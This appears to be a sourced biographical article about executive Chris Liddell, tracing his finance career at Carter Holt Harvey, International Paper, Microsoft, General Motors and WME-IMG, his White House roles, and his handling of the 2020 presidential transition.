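# Chris Liddell: career in business, the White House and on Anthropic's board

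## Education and early career, to 2005

Chris Liddell is a New Zealand-American executive, born in 1958, who ran the finances of International Paper, Microsoft and General Motors, served in Donald Trump's White House from 2017 to 2021, and joined the board of the AI company Anthropic in February 2026. Before moving to the United States he spent nearly twenty years in New Zealand business, at an investment bank and then at the forestry company Carter Holt Harvey. His main posts are:

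- 1983–1995: Jarden, later CS First Boston New Zealand (investment bank), rising to joint chief executive
- 1995–2002: Carter Holt Harvey, first as chief financial officer, then as chief executive from May 1999
- 2002–2005: International Paper, as chief financial officer from March 2003
- 2005–2009: Microsoft, chief financial officer
- 2010–2011: General Motors, vice chairman and chief financial officer
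- 2014–2016: WME-IMG (entertainment and sport, later renamed Endeavor), chief financial officer
- 2017–2021: the White House, as a deputy chief of staff from March 2018
- Since February 2026: Anthropic, director

A chief financial officer (CFO) is the executive responsible for a company's accounts, funding, budgets and dealings with investors. When it announced Liddell's appointment, Microsoft (2005) said the post covered accounting, strategic planning, treasury (the management of cash and borrowing), tax, audit and investor relations. The finance chiefs of large companies whom strategy+business interviewed in 2004 spent at least half their time on work outside the traditional role. A CFO may also have to prepare an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public on a stock exchange, as Liddell did at General Motors in 2010.

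### Engineering, Oxford and investment banking

Liddell attended Mount Albert Grammar School in Auckland from 1971 to 1975 and finished as dux, the top academic pupil, according to the school's *New White House role for Chris Liddell*. He then took an honours degree in engineering at the University of Auckland. The university's *Auckland University graduate Microsoft's CFO* (2005) gives his field as civil engineering.

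In a mid-2001 profile for the New Zealand Herald, Carroll du Chateau wrote that Liddell was nominated for a Rhodes Scholarship in 1979, missed the award, and "begged, stole and borrowed" the money to go to Oxford anyway. He took a Master of Philosophy (MPhil) in economic and management studies at Worcester College. Decades later he gave NZ$450,000 to send Auckland students to Oxford for postgraduate study. Kiwiblog's *Profile of Chris Liddell* (2018), summarising an article on the news site Stuff, linked the gift to the scholarship he had missed.

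Liddell worked as an engineer for six months, at the consultancy Beca Carter. In 1983 he joined the investment bank Jarden. He began as an analyst, according to NBR's *LIDDELL, Chris*. The firm became CS First Boston New Zealand, and after about ten years Liddell was running it jointly with Bill Trotter. Trotter told du Chateau that by the time Liddell left he was "the top investment banker in the country", though no deals or figures accompany the claim. Paul Harris, another colleague from the bank, said Liddell was probably the most competitive person he had ever met.

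### Carter Holt Harvey

In 1995, aged 36, Liddell decided to stay in New Zealand and moved into industry as CFO of Carter Holt Harvey, the second-largest company on the New Zealand stock exchange. The company grew plantation forests and sold logs. It also made timber, panels, pulp, paper, tissue and packaging, and owned a chain of building-supply shops. International Paper, an American company and the world's largest forest products business, owned a little over half of its shares.

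Liddell arrived in good times, but they ended quickly. Net earnings peaked at NZ$453 million in 1996, Libby Middlebrook later reported in the Herald, before a worldwide slump in commodity prices. Mark Reynolds, also of the Herald, wrote that the CFO's part in the response was to cut costs, sell non-core businesses, reduce debt and consolidate subsidiaries. Meanwhile, the company turned towards Australia, whose share of sales rose from 10 to 40 per cent in three years.

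Accounts differ on how Liddell became chief executive. Du Chateau wrote that he went straight from four years as CFO to the top job. Reynolds, writing at the time of the promotion, reported that he left the finance post in early 1998, ran the wood products group, and became deputy managing director and chief operating officer in early 1999. On Reynolds's account, he had some experience of running an operating business before he took charge of the whole company. He became chief executive in mid-May 1999, when his predecessor John Faraci returned to the United States. Carter Holt Harvey (2002) announced that Peter Springford would succeed him on 1 December 2002.

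Reynolds noted in *Kiwi in control at Carter* that he was the first New Zealander in the job since International Paper took control in 1992. The two previous chief executives, David Oskin and Faraci, were Americans sent by the parent company. Liddell later told Pam Graham of the Herald that International Paper had wanted fast-growing forests and access to Asian markets, and that the investment also gave executives of what was then a largely domestic American company practice in working abroad. A local chief executive therefore took a post that the parent had been using to train its own people. The change extended well beyond his post. In *Changes at IP appear good for Carter Holt*, Graham quoted the analyst David Stanley as saying that by early 2003 only one of Carter Holt's top 30 executives was American.

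#### What Liddell sold, bought and reorganised

The largest transaction came within a year, when Carter Holt sold its 30 per cent interest in Copec, a Chilean conglomerate with forestry interests, for NZ$2.5 billion (US$1.23 billion). In April 2000, EUWID's *News in brief* reported International Paper's statement that most of the proceeds would go towards paying down Carter Holt's debt. Carter Holt then bought the Tasman pulp mill at Kawerau for NZ$311 million and paid NZ$423 million for panel and sawmill plants belonging to the Australian company CSR. It also finished a NZ$300 million upgrade of its Kinleith pulp and paper mill. In 2002 it sold its paper distribution businesses for A$61 million. Liddell explained in the Carter Holt Harvey announcement that a business had to offer a prospect of leadership and growth as well as steady profits.

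In December 1999 the conservation society Forest and Bird publicly criticised the company, in *Native Forest Sale Breach of Forest Accord*, for selling 11,000 hectares of native forest east of Taupo to a private buyer without legal covenants to protect it.

Liddell's most unusual decision was to replace the company's six large groups, from April 2001, with 32 smaller business units, each with its own chief executive and responsible for its own profit. (Du Chateau counted 33 a few months later.) According to Paula Oliver, the Herald's forestry writer, Liddell believed that people in a company of 12,000 find it hard to see what difference they make, and that New Zealanders and Australians are best at running small or medium-sized firms. He expected smaller units to be closer to their customers and to decide faster, while the group kept the advantages of size in borrowing and purchasing. He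 planned to rank the unit heads against one another and to cut the corporate centre to 10 or 12 people, with functions such as human resources selling their services as separate businesses. The company also ran a staff ideas scheme with a NZ$15 million venture fund. The scheme drew 509 ideas in its first year and led to six new businesses.

The structure later changed, and the company had 17 units by 2005, when The Engineer described it. It is hard to tell whether the break-up itself raised profits, because it took effect just as the company's markets collapsed.

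#### The results

Net earnings under Liddell, as Middlebrook, Oliver and the company's own releases gave them, ran as follows:

| Period | Net earnings (NZ$ million) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 1999 | 62 | Commodity slump, before Liddell took over |
| Year to March 2000 | 202 | Copec sale; better pulp and paper prices |
| Year to March 2001 | 237 | Strong first half, then a building slump |
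| Nine months to December 2001 | 6 | Pulp, log and Australian building markets near their lows |
| Year to December 2002 | 137 | Recovery in log prices and housing |

The first year's leap in profit included a gain of NZ$362 million from the Copec sale, as Middlebrook reported, which was more than that year's entire net profit. The underlying business also improved. Operating earnings in pulp, paper and tissue rose from NZ$4 million to NZ$64 million, and a cost programme called Genesis was saving money across the company, though packaging earnings fell. The following year's profit of NZ$237 million was also uneven, with only NZ$19 million coming from the final quarter, according to Oliver.

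"Our results are lousy at the moment," Liddell told du Chateau in 2001, adding that he was convinced the company was on the right track. He responded by reducing working capital by NZ$100 million, cutting overheads and freezing senior salaries, as Carter Holt Harvey described at the end of that year. When profits recovered in the first half of 2002, he attributed the improvement equally to better markets and to management, in a July release by Carter Holt Harvey (2002).

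The Kinleith mill lost more than NZ$13 million in the first nine months of 2002, and Liddell called its restructuring "urgent" in Carter Holt Harvey's third-quarter announcement. Workers fought the plan to outsource jobs. By early 2003, under Springford, the mill had 415 direct and 173 indirect employees, compared with 770 a year earlier.

Liddell's supporters could point to a much stronger company at the end of his tenure. Carter Holt Harvey's *CHH Announces Strong Year End Result* (2003) reported that operating earnings for 2002 had doubled to NZ$333 million and that net debt stood at 19 per cent of total capitalisation. Springford said the credit for these figures belonged to the team he had inherited. But Graham reported that the company earned 6.9 per cent on the money invested in it, less than the 11 per cent cost of that money, counting both interest and the return that shareholders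 expect. The shares stood at NZ$1.63 on the day Liddell's move became public, down from NZ$1.84 in 2000 after the Copec sale and more than 60 per cent below the value of the assets behind them. "The jury is still out," Graham wrote. The analyst Don Turkington thought Liddell had done a very good job but had not finished it.

Decisions made under Liddell improved the balance sheet and made the portfolio more coherent. Profitability mostly followed prices he did not control, falling in 2001 and rising in 2002.

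Sources usually describe Carter Holt at his departure as having about 330,000 hectares of forest and NZ$3.75 billion in annual sales, although Graham put revenue for 2002 at NZ$4.14 billion. The move surprised people because Liddell had often said he was committed to staying in New Zealand. He called it a normal career move in a global company, but the Herald wrote in *Time to go says CHH stalwart* that he had been "abruptly moved". He kept his seat on the Carter Holt board.

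### International Paper

Liddell joined International Paper's head office in Stamford, Connecticut, in December 2002 as vice president for finance. Faraci, the CFO, became president of the company in February 2003. Liddell succeeded him as CFO in March, as Treasury & Risk's *RECENT RECRUIT NAMED CFO* (2003) reported. International Paper had annual sales of about US$24 billion and was roughly ten times the size of Carter Holt.

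International Paper had heavy debt and thin returns, problems already familiar to Liddell. Part of its response was to replace old, expensive debt while interest rates were low. According to *Form 10-K* (2005), its annual report to the US securities regulator, in January 2004 the company retired about US$1 billion of debt with an average rate of 8.05 per cent, using newly issued notes at 4.25 and 5.5 per cent. In April it retired another US$1 billion at 8.125 per cent with new notes at 4 and 5.25 per cent. The two exchanges cut annual interest by about US$68 million before tax, but retiring debt early cost the company US$92 million before tax that year.

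The company's long-term and short-term debt together came to about US$13.0 billion at the end of 2002, US$15.5 billion at the end of 2003 and US$14.6 billion at the end of 2004. On these figures debt rose during Liddell's time, but much of the 2003 increase came from borrowing US$1 billion in December to repay other debt in January, and from new accounting rules that classified some securities as debt. In 2004 the company reduced its debt by a net US$900 million or so, and by February 2005 it had repaid another US$750 million. Its target was US$12 billion by the end of 2006.

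Asset sales supplied much of the cash. International Paper sold Weldwood, its Canadian pulp and wood business, for about US$1.1 billion, and forestland in Maine and New Hampshire for about US$250 million. By the end of January 2005 it had used the proceeds to repay roughly US$1.3 billion of debt, according to Lesprom Network's *International Paper Reports Higher Fourth Quarter Earnings from Continuing Operations* (2005). The company lost US$711 million after tax on the Weldwood sale, enough to turn a profit of US$478 million from continuing businesses into a net loss of US$35 million for 2004. The finance department had at first overstated the Weldwood loss by US$79 million because it left out currency adjustments, and International Paper had to restate its third-quarter accounts.

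Liddell explained International Paper's approach to land on an earnings call in February 2004 (transcript published by the investment site Statementdog as *International Paper Co (IP) 2003 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, 2004). The company owned or managed 8.3 million acres in the United States, worth at least two to three times their book value. When the price of standing timber was low, as it was then, the company would sell more land and cut fewer trees, and when the price recovered it would do the reverse. He argued that land sales were therefore a normal part of the business and should not count as one-off gains. He said the company planned to sell a further 2 to 3 million acres over several years. This was a reasonable way to get value from an idle asset, but the company could sell each acre only once, and its earnings from land sales fell by US$95 million in 2004.

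Return on investment was 2.9 per cent in 2003 and 3.9 per cent in 2004, far below the 9 per cent that Faraci had set as the goal for normal market conditions. Liddell told investors that cost savings in 2003 had been worth 40 cents a share, but that higher wood and energy prices had offset 36 cents of that.

On 25 April 2005 International Paper (2005) announced Liddell's resignation. Faraci, by then chairman and chief executive, credited him with a "pivotal role" at both companies. Liddell started at Microsoft on 9 May and gave up his Carter Holt directorship the same month. Later that year International Paper sold its half of Carter Holt to Rank Group, a New Zealand investment company, for US$1.14 billion. New Zealand Printer reported that most of the money would go to reducing debt.

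## Finance chief at Microsoft, General Motors and WME-IMG, 2005 to 2016

### Microsoft: more acquisitions and less cash

When Liddell arrived in May 2005, Microsoft's share price had stagnated and investors were pressing the company to use its huge cash holdings. He had no background in technology. Charlie Songhurst, a strategy manager who worked closely with him, said in Reuters' *CFO brings philosophy of change to Microsoft* (2008) that few people would have bet on a "New Zealand paper guy" prospering there.

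Microsoft had long believed that, with enough time and money, it could build its own technology to compete with anyone. Reuters reported that Liddell successfully challenged that belief. The company tripled its rate of acquisitions and completed nearly 50, most of them small, in less than three years. In one year it bought 24 companies at prices between US$10 million and US$6 billion, according to The CFO's *Microsoft's group CFO, Chris Liddell* (2007). A former employee told Reuters that Liddell had pushed Microsoft, which had relied mostly on its own ideas, to invite proposals from investment bankers. Each division also looked for companies to buy. Liddell told The CFO that a purchase had to exceed US$10 million, and probably US$100 million, to reach him. US$100 million was worth about one cent a share.

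Liddell described his effect on Microsoft's spending as modest, "a 10° swing". The company had always concentrated on increasing revenue. He wanted to make sure managers did not treat revenue above the forecast as permission to spend more, and he paid closer attention to growth in staff numbers.

Microsoft's cash pile shrank from a peak of US$64 billion to US$21 billion by early 2008. Liddell's predecessor, John Connors, had already paid out US$32 billion in a single special dividend in 2004, though Reuters credited Liddell with the reduction. Liddell kept returning money as the business earned more, and Microsoft spent US$54 billion on dividends and share buybacks in two financial years.

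Liddell told the magazine CFO in 2008 that finance chiefs guard the books, drive efficiency or help to set the company's strategy, and that he saw himself mainly as a strategist. Copying a habit of Bill Gates, he had asked his finance staff to write papers on what they could do differently, and received more than 200. The department adopted a proposal to rotate staff through posts at headquarters, but not one to finance a toll bridge across Lake Washington. Liddell's Oxford MPhil was in economic and management studies, but CFO and Reuters described it as a master's in philosophy, and he went along with this in his printed answer to CFO.

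### aQuantive and Yahoo

By 2007 Microsoft was far behind Google in online advertising. Its advertising sales in 2006 were US$1.61 billion, compared with Google's US$10.6 billion (Bass and Mullaney, 2007, *Microsoft Agrees to Purchase AQuantive for $6 Billion*, Bloomberg). In April 2007 Google announced it would buy DoubleClick, which placed and measured web advertisements, for US$3.1 billion. Yahoo and the advertising group WPP quickly made purchases of their own.

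On 18 May Microsoft agreed to pay about US$6 billion in cash for aQuantive, a competitor of DoubleClick with about 2,600 employees. Microsoft (2007) listed aQuantive's three main businesses: Avenue A | Razorfish, an advertising agency; Atlas, a set of software tools for running campaigns; and DRIVEpm, which matched advertisers with space on websites. Ballmer, the chief executive, and Kevin Johnson, who ran the division that included online services, presented the purchase as a way to sell advertising across the whole internet, not only on Microsoft's own sites.

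The price was US$66.50 a share, 85 per cent above the previous day's close and more than 29 times the earnings that aQuantive expected for 2008. Analysts at Citigroup and Piper Jaffray had thought a buyer might pay US$39 to US$42. "Microsoft was getting desperate," said Sameet Sinha, an analyst at Kaufman Brothers. Liddell told investors that Microsoft had beaten other bidders, was willing to pay more for acquisitions that produced growth, and had the "economic firepower" for further purchases.

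Less than nine months later, on 1 February 2008, Microsoft made a far larger bid, offering US$31 a share for Yahoo, or US$44.6 billion, a premium of 62 per cent. Microsoft (2008) proposed to pay half in cash and half in its own shares, and expected the combination to produce at least US$1 billion a year in savings and other gains. The cash half would have used nearly all the money Microsoft had in the bank. In the weeks before the offer, Songhurst's team had come in on Sunday mornings for planning sessions known as "church with Liddell", where he repeatedly tested the US$1 billion figure and questioned the team's reasons for wanting the deal. Liddell was one of four executives who presented the offer to the press.

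Microsoft was willing to pay US$33 a share, about US$5 billion more in total than its earlier offer, but Yahoo wanted at least US$37, and Ballmer withdrew on 3 May. In a letter published by Microsoft (2008), he explained that he would not appeal directly to Yahoo's shareholders because he expected Yahoo to respond by handing some of its search advertising to Google, which would make the company less worth buying. Less than a year earlier, Microsoft had paid a very high price for aQuantive. Ballmer presented the decision to withdraw as his own, and Liddell's part in setting the limit is not public.

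### Cost cuts and the first bonds

The recession began to hurt Microsoft's sales in late 2008. In January 2009 Microsoft (2009) announced that it would eliminate up to 5,000 jobs over 18 months, 1,400 of them that day. It expected its measures to cut annual running costs by US$1.5 billion and that year's capital spending by US$700 million. AP (2009) reported that Liddell led a wider effort to cut US$3 billion, which included wage freezes, less travel and Microsoft's first mass layoffs. Microsoft (2009) measured the US$3 billion against its original plan for the year, so the figure includes cancelled spending growth as well as actual reductions.

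By February 2008, Liddell wanted Microsoft to issue debt, which it had not done in 33 years. The finance team had to persuade the board to take on significant debt alongside a US$40 billion share buyback, according to Treasury & Risk's *Silver AHA Winner in Liquidity Management* (2009). It then obtained the highest possible credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In September 2008, as credit markets were collapsing, Microsoft began selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, and paid less than 0.2 per cent in interest.

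The first bond sale followed on 11 May 2009, on terms set out by Microsoft (2009):

| Amount (US$) | Interest rate | Repayment due |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2.95 per cent | 2014 |
| 1 billion | 4.20 per cent | 2019 |
| 750 million | 5.20 per cent | 2039 |

Microsoft did not need the money from its first debt issue, as it had US$25.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Reuters' *Microsoft sells $3.75 billion in first debt issue* (2009). A spokesman said the company was taking advantage of good market conditions and its credit rating. Investors wanted to buy well over US$10 billion of the bonds. Robert Bishop, a portfolio manager at SCM Advisors, declined to buy because the yields "didn't seem like great value", which suggests that Microsoft had borrowed cheaply. George Zinn, the treasurer, said the borrowing lowered the company's overall cost of capital and would make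 it easier to finance a large acquisition later.

On 24 November 2009 Microsoft announced that Liddell would leave at the end of the year, and that he was looking for work that would take his career "beyond being a CFO". Accountancy Age's *Microsoft CFO Chris Liddell steps down* (2009) reported that he had told the New Zealand Herald he had achieved everything he wanted to at Microsoft.

Under Liddell, Microsoft made better use of its cash, borrowed at low rates, responded quickly to the recession and began to buy technology it might once have spent years building. Charles Di Bona, an analyst at Bernstein Research, saw the smaller cash pile as a sign of "a certain level of maturity" in the management. Analysts also praised Liddell's clear earnings presentations.

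### The aQuantive write-off

The main criticism of Liddell's tenure at Microsoft concerns the purchase of aQuantive, which had cost just over US$6.3 billion by the time it closed. In July 2012, two and a half years after Liddell left, Microsoft wrote down the value of its online division by US$6.2 billion, mostly because of aQuantive (Microsoft, 2012). The charge was for goodwill, the amount a buyer pays above the value of a company's identifiable net assets. It involved no new cash, but it produced a quarterly loss of US$492 million, Microsoft's first as a public company (Helm, 2012, *Write-down Triggers Quarterly Loss*). The online division had lost nearly US$9 billion since the purchase, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft takes $6.2B hit on ad deal* (2012). Microsoft had recovered some money in 2009 by selling Razorfish to the advertising group Publicis for US$530 million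 (Digiday, *Ouch*).

How much responsibility a CFO bears depends on which part of the failure one considers. The idea of buying an advertising company came from the business side. Hal Berenson, who had dealt with Microsoft's finance staff over possible acquisitions, wrote in *Acknowledging the aQuantive Mistake* (2012) that Johnson and his team made the case and Ballmer approved it. Berenson added that Ballmer would have examined the numbers himself, whatever the finance department gave him.

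Liddell also had little control over what happened next. Brian McAndrews, aQuantive's chief executive, ran the combined advertising group and reported to Johnson. Former aQuantive staff told GeekWire that Microsoft put its effort into search, while aQuantive's strength was display advertising (banners and other graphical ads on web pages). They also described a culture built around engineering and Windows, the loss of their best people and too many separate businesses to integrate. Atlas had been growing by 40 per cent a year when Microsoft bought it, and one former manager thought the acquisition could easily have paid for itself if Microsoft had let it. The former staff had their own work to defend, but it is hard to blame the finance department for the later neglect of a growing business.

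Testing whether an acquisition is worth its price is central to a CFO's work, and Liddell publicly defended the purchase of aQuantive. At US$42 a share, the top of the analysts' range, aQuantive would have cost about US$3.8 billion. Microsoft paid about US$2.2 billion more than that, a difference equal to roughly a third of the eventual write-down. Berenson thought aQuantive was worth a few hundred million dollars at most. In Liddell's defence, rival bidders had driven the price up, and losing the company to one of them would have left Microsoft further behind.

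Berenson also believed that the attention and money devoted to aQuantive and Yahoo led other divisions to drop medium and large acquisitions that might have worked better. If so, the count of nearly 50 deals makes the strategy look better than it was, because most of them were small. Liddell shares responsibility for the price with Ballmer and Johnson, and if he takes credit for faster deal-making, he also has to accept some of the blame for the largest deal. But most of the loss came from other people's decisions about strategy and integration.

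### General Motors after the rescue

Liddell's next employer, General Motors (GM), had entered a government-backed bankruptcy in June 2009, and a new company took over its operations that July. The US Treasury put in US$49.5 billion, with US$13.4 billion provided under George W. Bush and US$36.1 billion under Barack Obama, according to the U.S. Treasury's *General Motors to Repurchase Treasury Preferred Stock*. In exchange, it received 60.8 per cent of the new company's common stock, and critics called the carmaker "Government Motors".

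General Motors' *Chris Liddell Named GM Vice Chairman and CFO* (2009) announced the appointment on 21 December. Liddell would run finance and accounting worldwide and report to Ed Whitacre, the chairman and chief executive, who also wanted his advice on corporate strategy. Liddell started in January 2010. GM's financial reporting then had a "material weakness", a flaw in accounting controls serious enough to let a significant error through. The company fixed the weakness during his time there, and in 2010 it made its first full-year profit since 2004.

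### The IPO, step by step

Selling shares to the public would let the government start reducing its stake in GM. The Treasury took a first formal step on 18 August 2010, when it agreed to be named as a seller in GM's registration statement, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before an IPO. *Treasury Department Agrees to Be Named as a Selling Shareholder* (U.S. Treasury, 2010) announced the decision.

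GM originally planned to offer 365 million common shares at US$26 to US$29 each. Demand was strong, and on 16 November GM raised the range to US$32 to US$33 (General Motors, *GM Raises Stock Offering Price Range and Increases Size*, 2010). The next morning it raised the number of common shares to 478 million (General Motors, 2010), and that evening it set the price at US$33, the top of the new range. According to Renaissance Capital's *General Motors prices IPO at $33* (2010), the offering had grown by 57 per cent from its original terms. Trading began in New York and Toronto on 18 November.

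GM sold preferred shares at the same time. These paid a dividend of 4.75 per cent and would convert automatically into common shares on 1 December 2013. The banks managing the sale also had 30 days to buy extra shares of both kinds on the same terms. They took up the whole option, as General Motors (2010) announced on 26 November. The figures in its two releases add up as follows:

| | Initial sale | Extra shares | Total (US$ billion) | Sold by |
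|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shares, US$33 each | 478 million | 71.7 million | 18.1 | Existing shareholders |
| Preferred shares, US$50 each | 87 million | 13 million | 5.0 | GM |
| Value (US$ billion) | 20.1 | 3.0 | 23.1 | |

The last column matters because GM itself sold only the preferred shares, although people often say it "raised" US$23.1 billion. The rest went to its owners, mainly the Treasury, which received US$13.5 billion once the extra shares were sold, according to IndustryWeek's *GM's IPO Nets $13.5 Billion for U.S. Treasury*. The Treasury's stake fell from 60.8 to 33.3 per cent.

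GM's offering was the largest IPO to that date if one counts common shares, preferred shares and the banks' extra shares together. The previous record was US$22.1 billion, set by a Chinese bank earlier that year (Los Angeles Times, *GM prices shares at $33, raising expectations for a big day tomorrow*, 2010). Without the extra shares, GM fell short of that record. Renaissance Capital, counting only common stock and no extra shares, ranked the sale third among IPOs on American exchanges, behind Visa in 2008 and the Italian power company Enel in 1999.

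The sale did not recover all the money taxpayers had invested. The Treasury still held about 500 million shares and needed to sell them for an average of US$53 each to break even, according to a New York Times calculation quoted by Michigan Public (2010). When GM agreed to buy back some of the government's shares in December 2012, the price was 23 per cent below the IPO price, Treasury & Risk (2012) reported. The U.S. Treasury later put its total recovery from GM at US$38.4 billion, about US$11 billion less than it had invested. It argued that the country would have lost more in jobs and tax revenue if the industry had been allowed to fail.

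The shares later fell, which suggests that Liddell and the banks got the sellers a good price in 2010. The size of the sale is weaker evidence of his skill, since it depended on how much the government owned and wanted to sell.

### Leaving General Motors

On 10 March 2011, less than four months after the IPO, GM announced that Liddell would leave on 1 April. The release, reproduced by Autoblog (2011), linked his departure to the completion of the offering. Liddell said he had come to help rebuild the company. According to Fox Business' *GM CFO Chris Liddell Leaving Company*, he told reporters that he had been "anguishing" over the decision for several weeks and that it had "absolutely nothing to do with the financial performance or the internal workings" of GM. "I don't want to be another CFO again," he added.

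The press had another explanation for Liddell's departure, which was that GM had passed him over for chief executive. When he joined, people had regarded him as a possible successor to Whitacre, but in August 2010 GM named Dan Akerson as the next chief executive. Industry observers immediately began to speculate that Liddell would leave, according to International Business Times' *GM CFO to leave after missing out on top job*. Liddell played down the idea that he resented being passed over, and GM said that leaving was his decision. The two explanations are quite compatible, because he had left Microsoft to move beyond finance, and GM no longer offered him an obvious way to do so once it had a new chief executive.

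Akerson called Liddell "a major contributor during a pivotal time in the company's history". He credited him with guiding the IPO, four consecutive profitable quarters, a stronger balance sheet and the repair of the financial reporting process, as IndustryWeek's *GM's CFO Leaves* (2011) reported. The accounting repair and the return to profit are matters of record, though statements about departing executives tend to be generous. Liddell's successor was the treasurer, Daniel Ammann, another New Zealander and GM's fourth CFO in three years. Treasury & Risk's *Ammann Named GM CFO* (2011) said Liddell had presided over GM's emergence from bankruptcy, but that happened six months before he arrived.

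### WME-IMG, Xero and the Next Foundation

After planning Mitt Romney's possible presidential transition in 2012, Liddell became a CFO again in 2014, at WME-IMG. The company was formed that year when the Hollywood talent agency WME bought IMG, a sports, fashion and media business, for about US$2.4 billion, with backing from the private equity firm Silver Lake. Liddell stayed until 2016. A talent agency's income comes mainly from commissions on its clients' earnings, but the new group also had events and media rights to manage in many countries, debt from the purchase, and outside investors who expected a return. A finance chief from large industrial companies was a sensible choice for combining two sets of accounts and budgets and dealing with lenders. Because WME-IMG was private, outsiders have little evidence by which to judge his work there.

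In 2014 Liddell also became chairman of Xero, a New Zealand company that sells online accounting software. Its founder and chief executive, Rod Drury, said that annualised subscription revenue had tripled during Liddell's tenure, though as chairman Liddell oversaw management and did not run the business. He was also founding chairman of the Next Foundation, a NZ$100 million New Zealand fund for environmental and education projects. The foundation supported a ten-year effort to control pests and bring back native birds across 34,000 hectares of Egmont National Park. In the 2016 New Year Honours he received the Companion of the New Zealand Order of Merit for his business career and philanthropy. He gave up the Xero chairmanship to join Donald Trump's incoming administration.

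## White House service and presidential transitions

### The Romney Readiness Project

A presidential transition is the handover of the US executive branch from one president to the next, including the preparation for it. The election winner has about 75 days to prepare executive orders, a budget and legislation, and to start filling some 4,000 posts, about 1,200 of which need Senate approval. Under the Presidential Transition Act of 1963, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, supports the incoming team. Much of that support, including money, offices and information, depends on ascertainment, the GSA's formal finding that a candidate has apparently won.

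Liddell first worked on a presidential transition in 2012, as executive director of Mitt Romney's transition planning, which Mike Leavitt, a former governor of Utah, chaired. Planning began in May. After Romney's nomination in August, the team used a 2010 law that offered candidates government help before the election, and its Washington office grew to almost 600 people by Election Day, according to Fortune (2016). The team wrote a plan for each department, a guide to staffing and running the White House, and a budget framework. It also listed candidates for the top agency jobs and set a timetable for their Senate confirmation.

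Romney lost, so nobody tried the plans in office. The team wrote up its work for later candidates and published it in 2013. In the Miller Center's *Measuring the drapes*, Liddell said that after losing, the team at least "had the benefit of time on our hands".

The project had some influence. In 2008 John McCain accused Barack Obama of "measuring the White House drapes", meaning that Obama presumed he had won, and McCain himself was reluctant to plan early. By 2020 candidates routinely planned for a transition. The Center for Presidential Transition's *The 2020-21 Presidential Transition* (2022) attributed the change to new laws, public education and especially the visibility of the 2012 preparations under Leavitt.

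### Technology and regulation

Liddell thought Romney's defeat had ended his chance of public service. He joined Donald Trump's transition partway through, giving up the Xero chairmanship. In January 2017 he became assistant to the president and director of strategic initiatives, on a salary of US$30,000, the minimum that qualified him for health insurance. The Karsh Institute of Democracy's *Chris Liddell* describes the job as overseeing efforts to streamline federal regulation and modernise the government's technology. An agency photograph from December 2017 shows him and Trump holding up a chart of the steps required to build a federal highway.

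In March 2017 Trump created the Office of American Innovation, a small White House team under his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, to bring in ideas from business. Liddell worked there on federal computer systems. About a month later Trump set up the American Technology Council, a group of senior officials meant to coordinate the government's use of information technology. Liddell became its director.

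The council's main product was a December 2017 report on modernising federal systems. It recommended that agencies move to commercial cloud services, share common services such as email and security, and focus protection on their most valuable data. That month Trump also signed a law creating a central fund from which agencies could borrow to replace old systems. The GSA set up teams of specialists to help agencies modernise, starting at the Department of Agriculture.

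These changes were useful but small. Congress initially put US$100 million into the fund, while the government was spending more than US$80 billion a year on information technology. Liddell cannot take sole credit for the fund, because the House of Representatives had passed an earlier version of the bill in 2016, before he arrived.

In March 2018 John Kelly, Trump's chief of staff, chose Liddell as deputy chief of staff for policy coordination. His job was to bring departments and White House offices to a decision on policies that involved several of them. Liddell later said, in a webinar published by the Hoover Institution (2024), that people who arrive wanting to run government like a business rarely succeed. He argued that a company answers mainly to its shareholders, while a White House has many objectives, some of them conflicting, and far more people with a say in each decision. He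 stayed until the end of the term, despite constant turnover in the administration.

### Artificial intelligence and "industries of the future"

Liddell's technology work extended to AI. On 6 December 2018, the heads of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm came to the White House to discuss AI, quantum computing, advanced manufacturing and 5G. The White House called it a listening session on how to secure American dominance in these fields. The meeting took place during a trade war with China, when relations between the administration and the technology industry were strained. Trump stopped by, but his daughter Ivanka was more active in coordinating the meeting, according to Fox Business' *Tech execs at White House field ideas for US dominance*.

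The administration called these fields "industries of the future" and later added synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. In 2019 Liddell spoke about them to the president's council of science advisers, which was to prepare a five-year plan for the industries, according to the American Institute of Physics. He coordinated policy in this area, but the White House science office had drawn up the list of industries and did much of the detailed work. He therefore had experience of AI policy in government, but it was fairly general, and there is little evidence that he designed any particular AI measure.

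### Preparing for two results

In January 2020 Liddell took the main White House deputies to an off-site meeting to set policy aims for the year and for a possible second term. That month he also had breakfast with Josh Bolten, a former chief of staff to George W. Bush, and David Marchick, director of the Center for Presidential Transition, a nonpartisan organisation that helps candidates and governments prepare for transitions. Bolten asked Liddell what he was planning in case Trump lost. "I guess I need to figure that out," Liddell replied, as Marchick recalled in Washington Monthly's *The Trump Official Who Did the Right Thing* (2022).

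The law required the White House to prepare for either election result. Liddell organised one council of White House officials and authorised another of agency transition directors. In April he sent agency heads a memo on their obligations. Agencies then prepared briefing books and plans for who would take over when political appointees left. Liddell met the deadlines for two transition reports, in May and August, according to a Politico article quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *Kiwi Chris Liddell weighs up quitting Trump team*.

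He also had to avoid provoking the president. With the agreement of Joe Biden's team, Liddell, Marchick and Bolten decided to keep the planning out of the press and out of the Oval Office. Liddell worked directly with Mary Gibert, the career official coordinating the transition across government, bypassing several layers of political appointees.

Ted Kaufman, the former senator who led Biden's transition, was sceptical of Liddell at first but found he could work with him through Marchick. Kaufman told Politico, in an interview reported by The New Zealand Herald, that only about half a dozen people knew of the arrangement, "as a protection to him". In late September, Marchick praised Liddell by name in a Politico article about the White House's preparations for Trump's departure. Liddell joked that he would avoid the Oval Office for a few days.

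That month the three men met for dinner and discussed five possible election results. Liddell's "nightmare" was a Biden victory that Trump refused to recognise.

### The delayed handover

Biden won the election of 3 November, and most news organisations called the result within a few days. But Emily Murphy, the head of the GSA, did not formally recognise his victory until 23 November. Until then his team could not receive important security briefings, meet agency officials or properly follow the federal response to COVID-19. The delay shortened the handover from 78 days to 57.

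Liddell had no authority over Murphy's decision. "We were literally sitting on our hands," he said in an interview Marchick recorded the day before the inauguration, summarized in the Center for Presidential Transition's *Chris Liddell on Trump’s Transition Out of Office* (2021).

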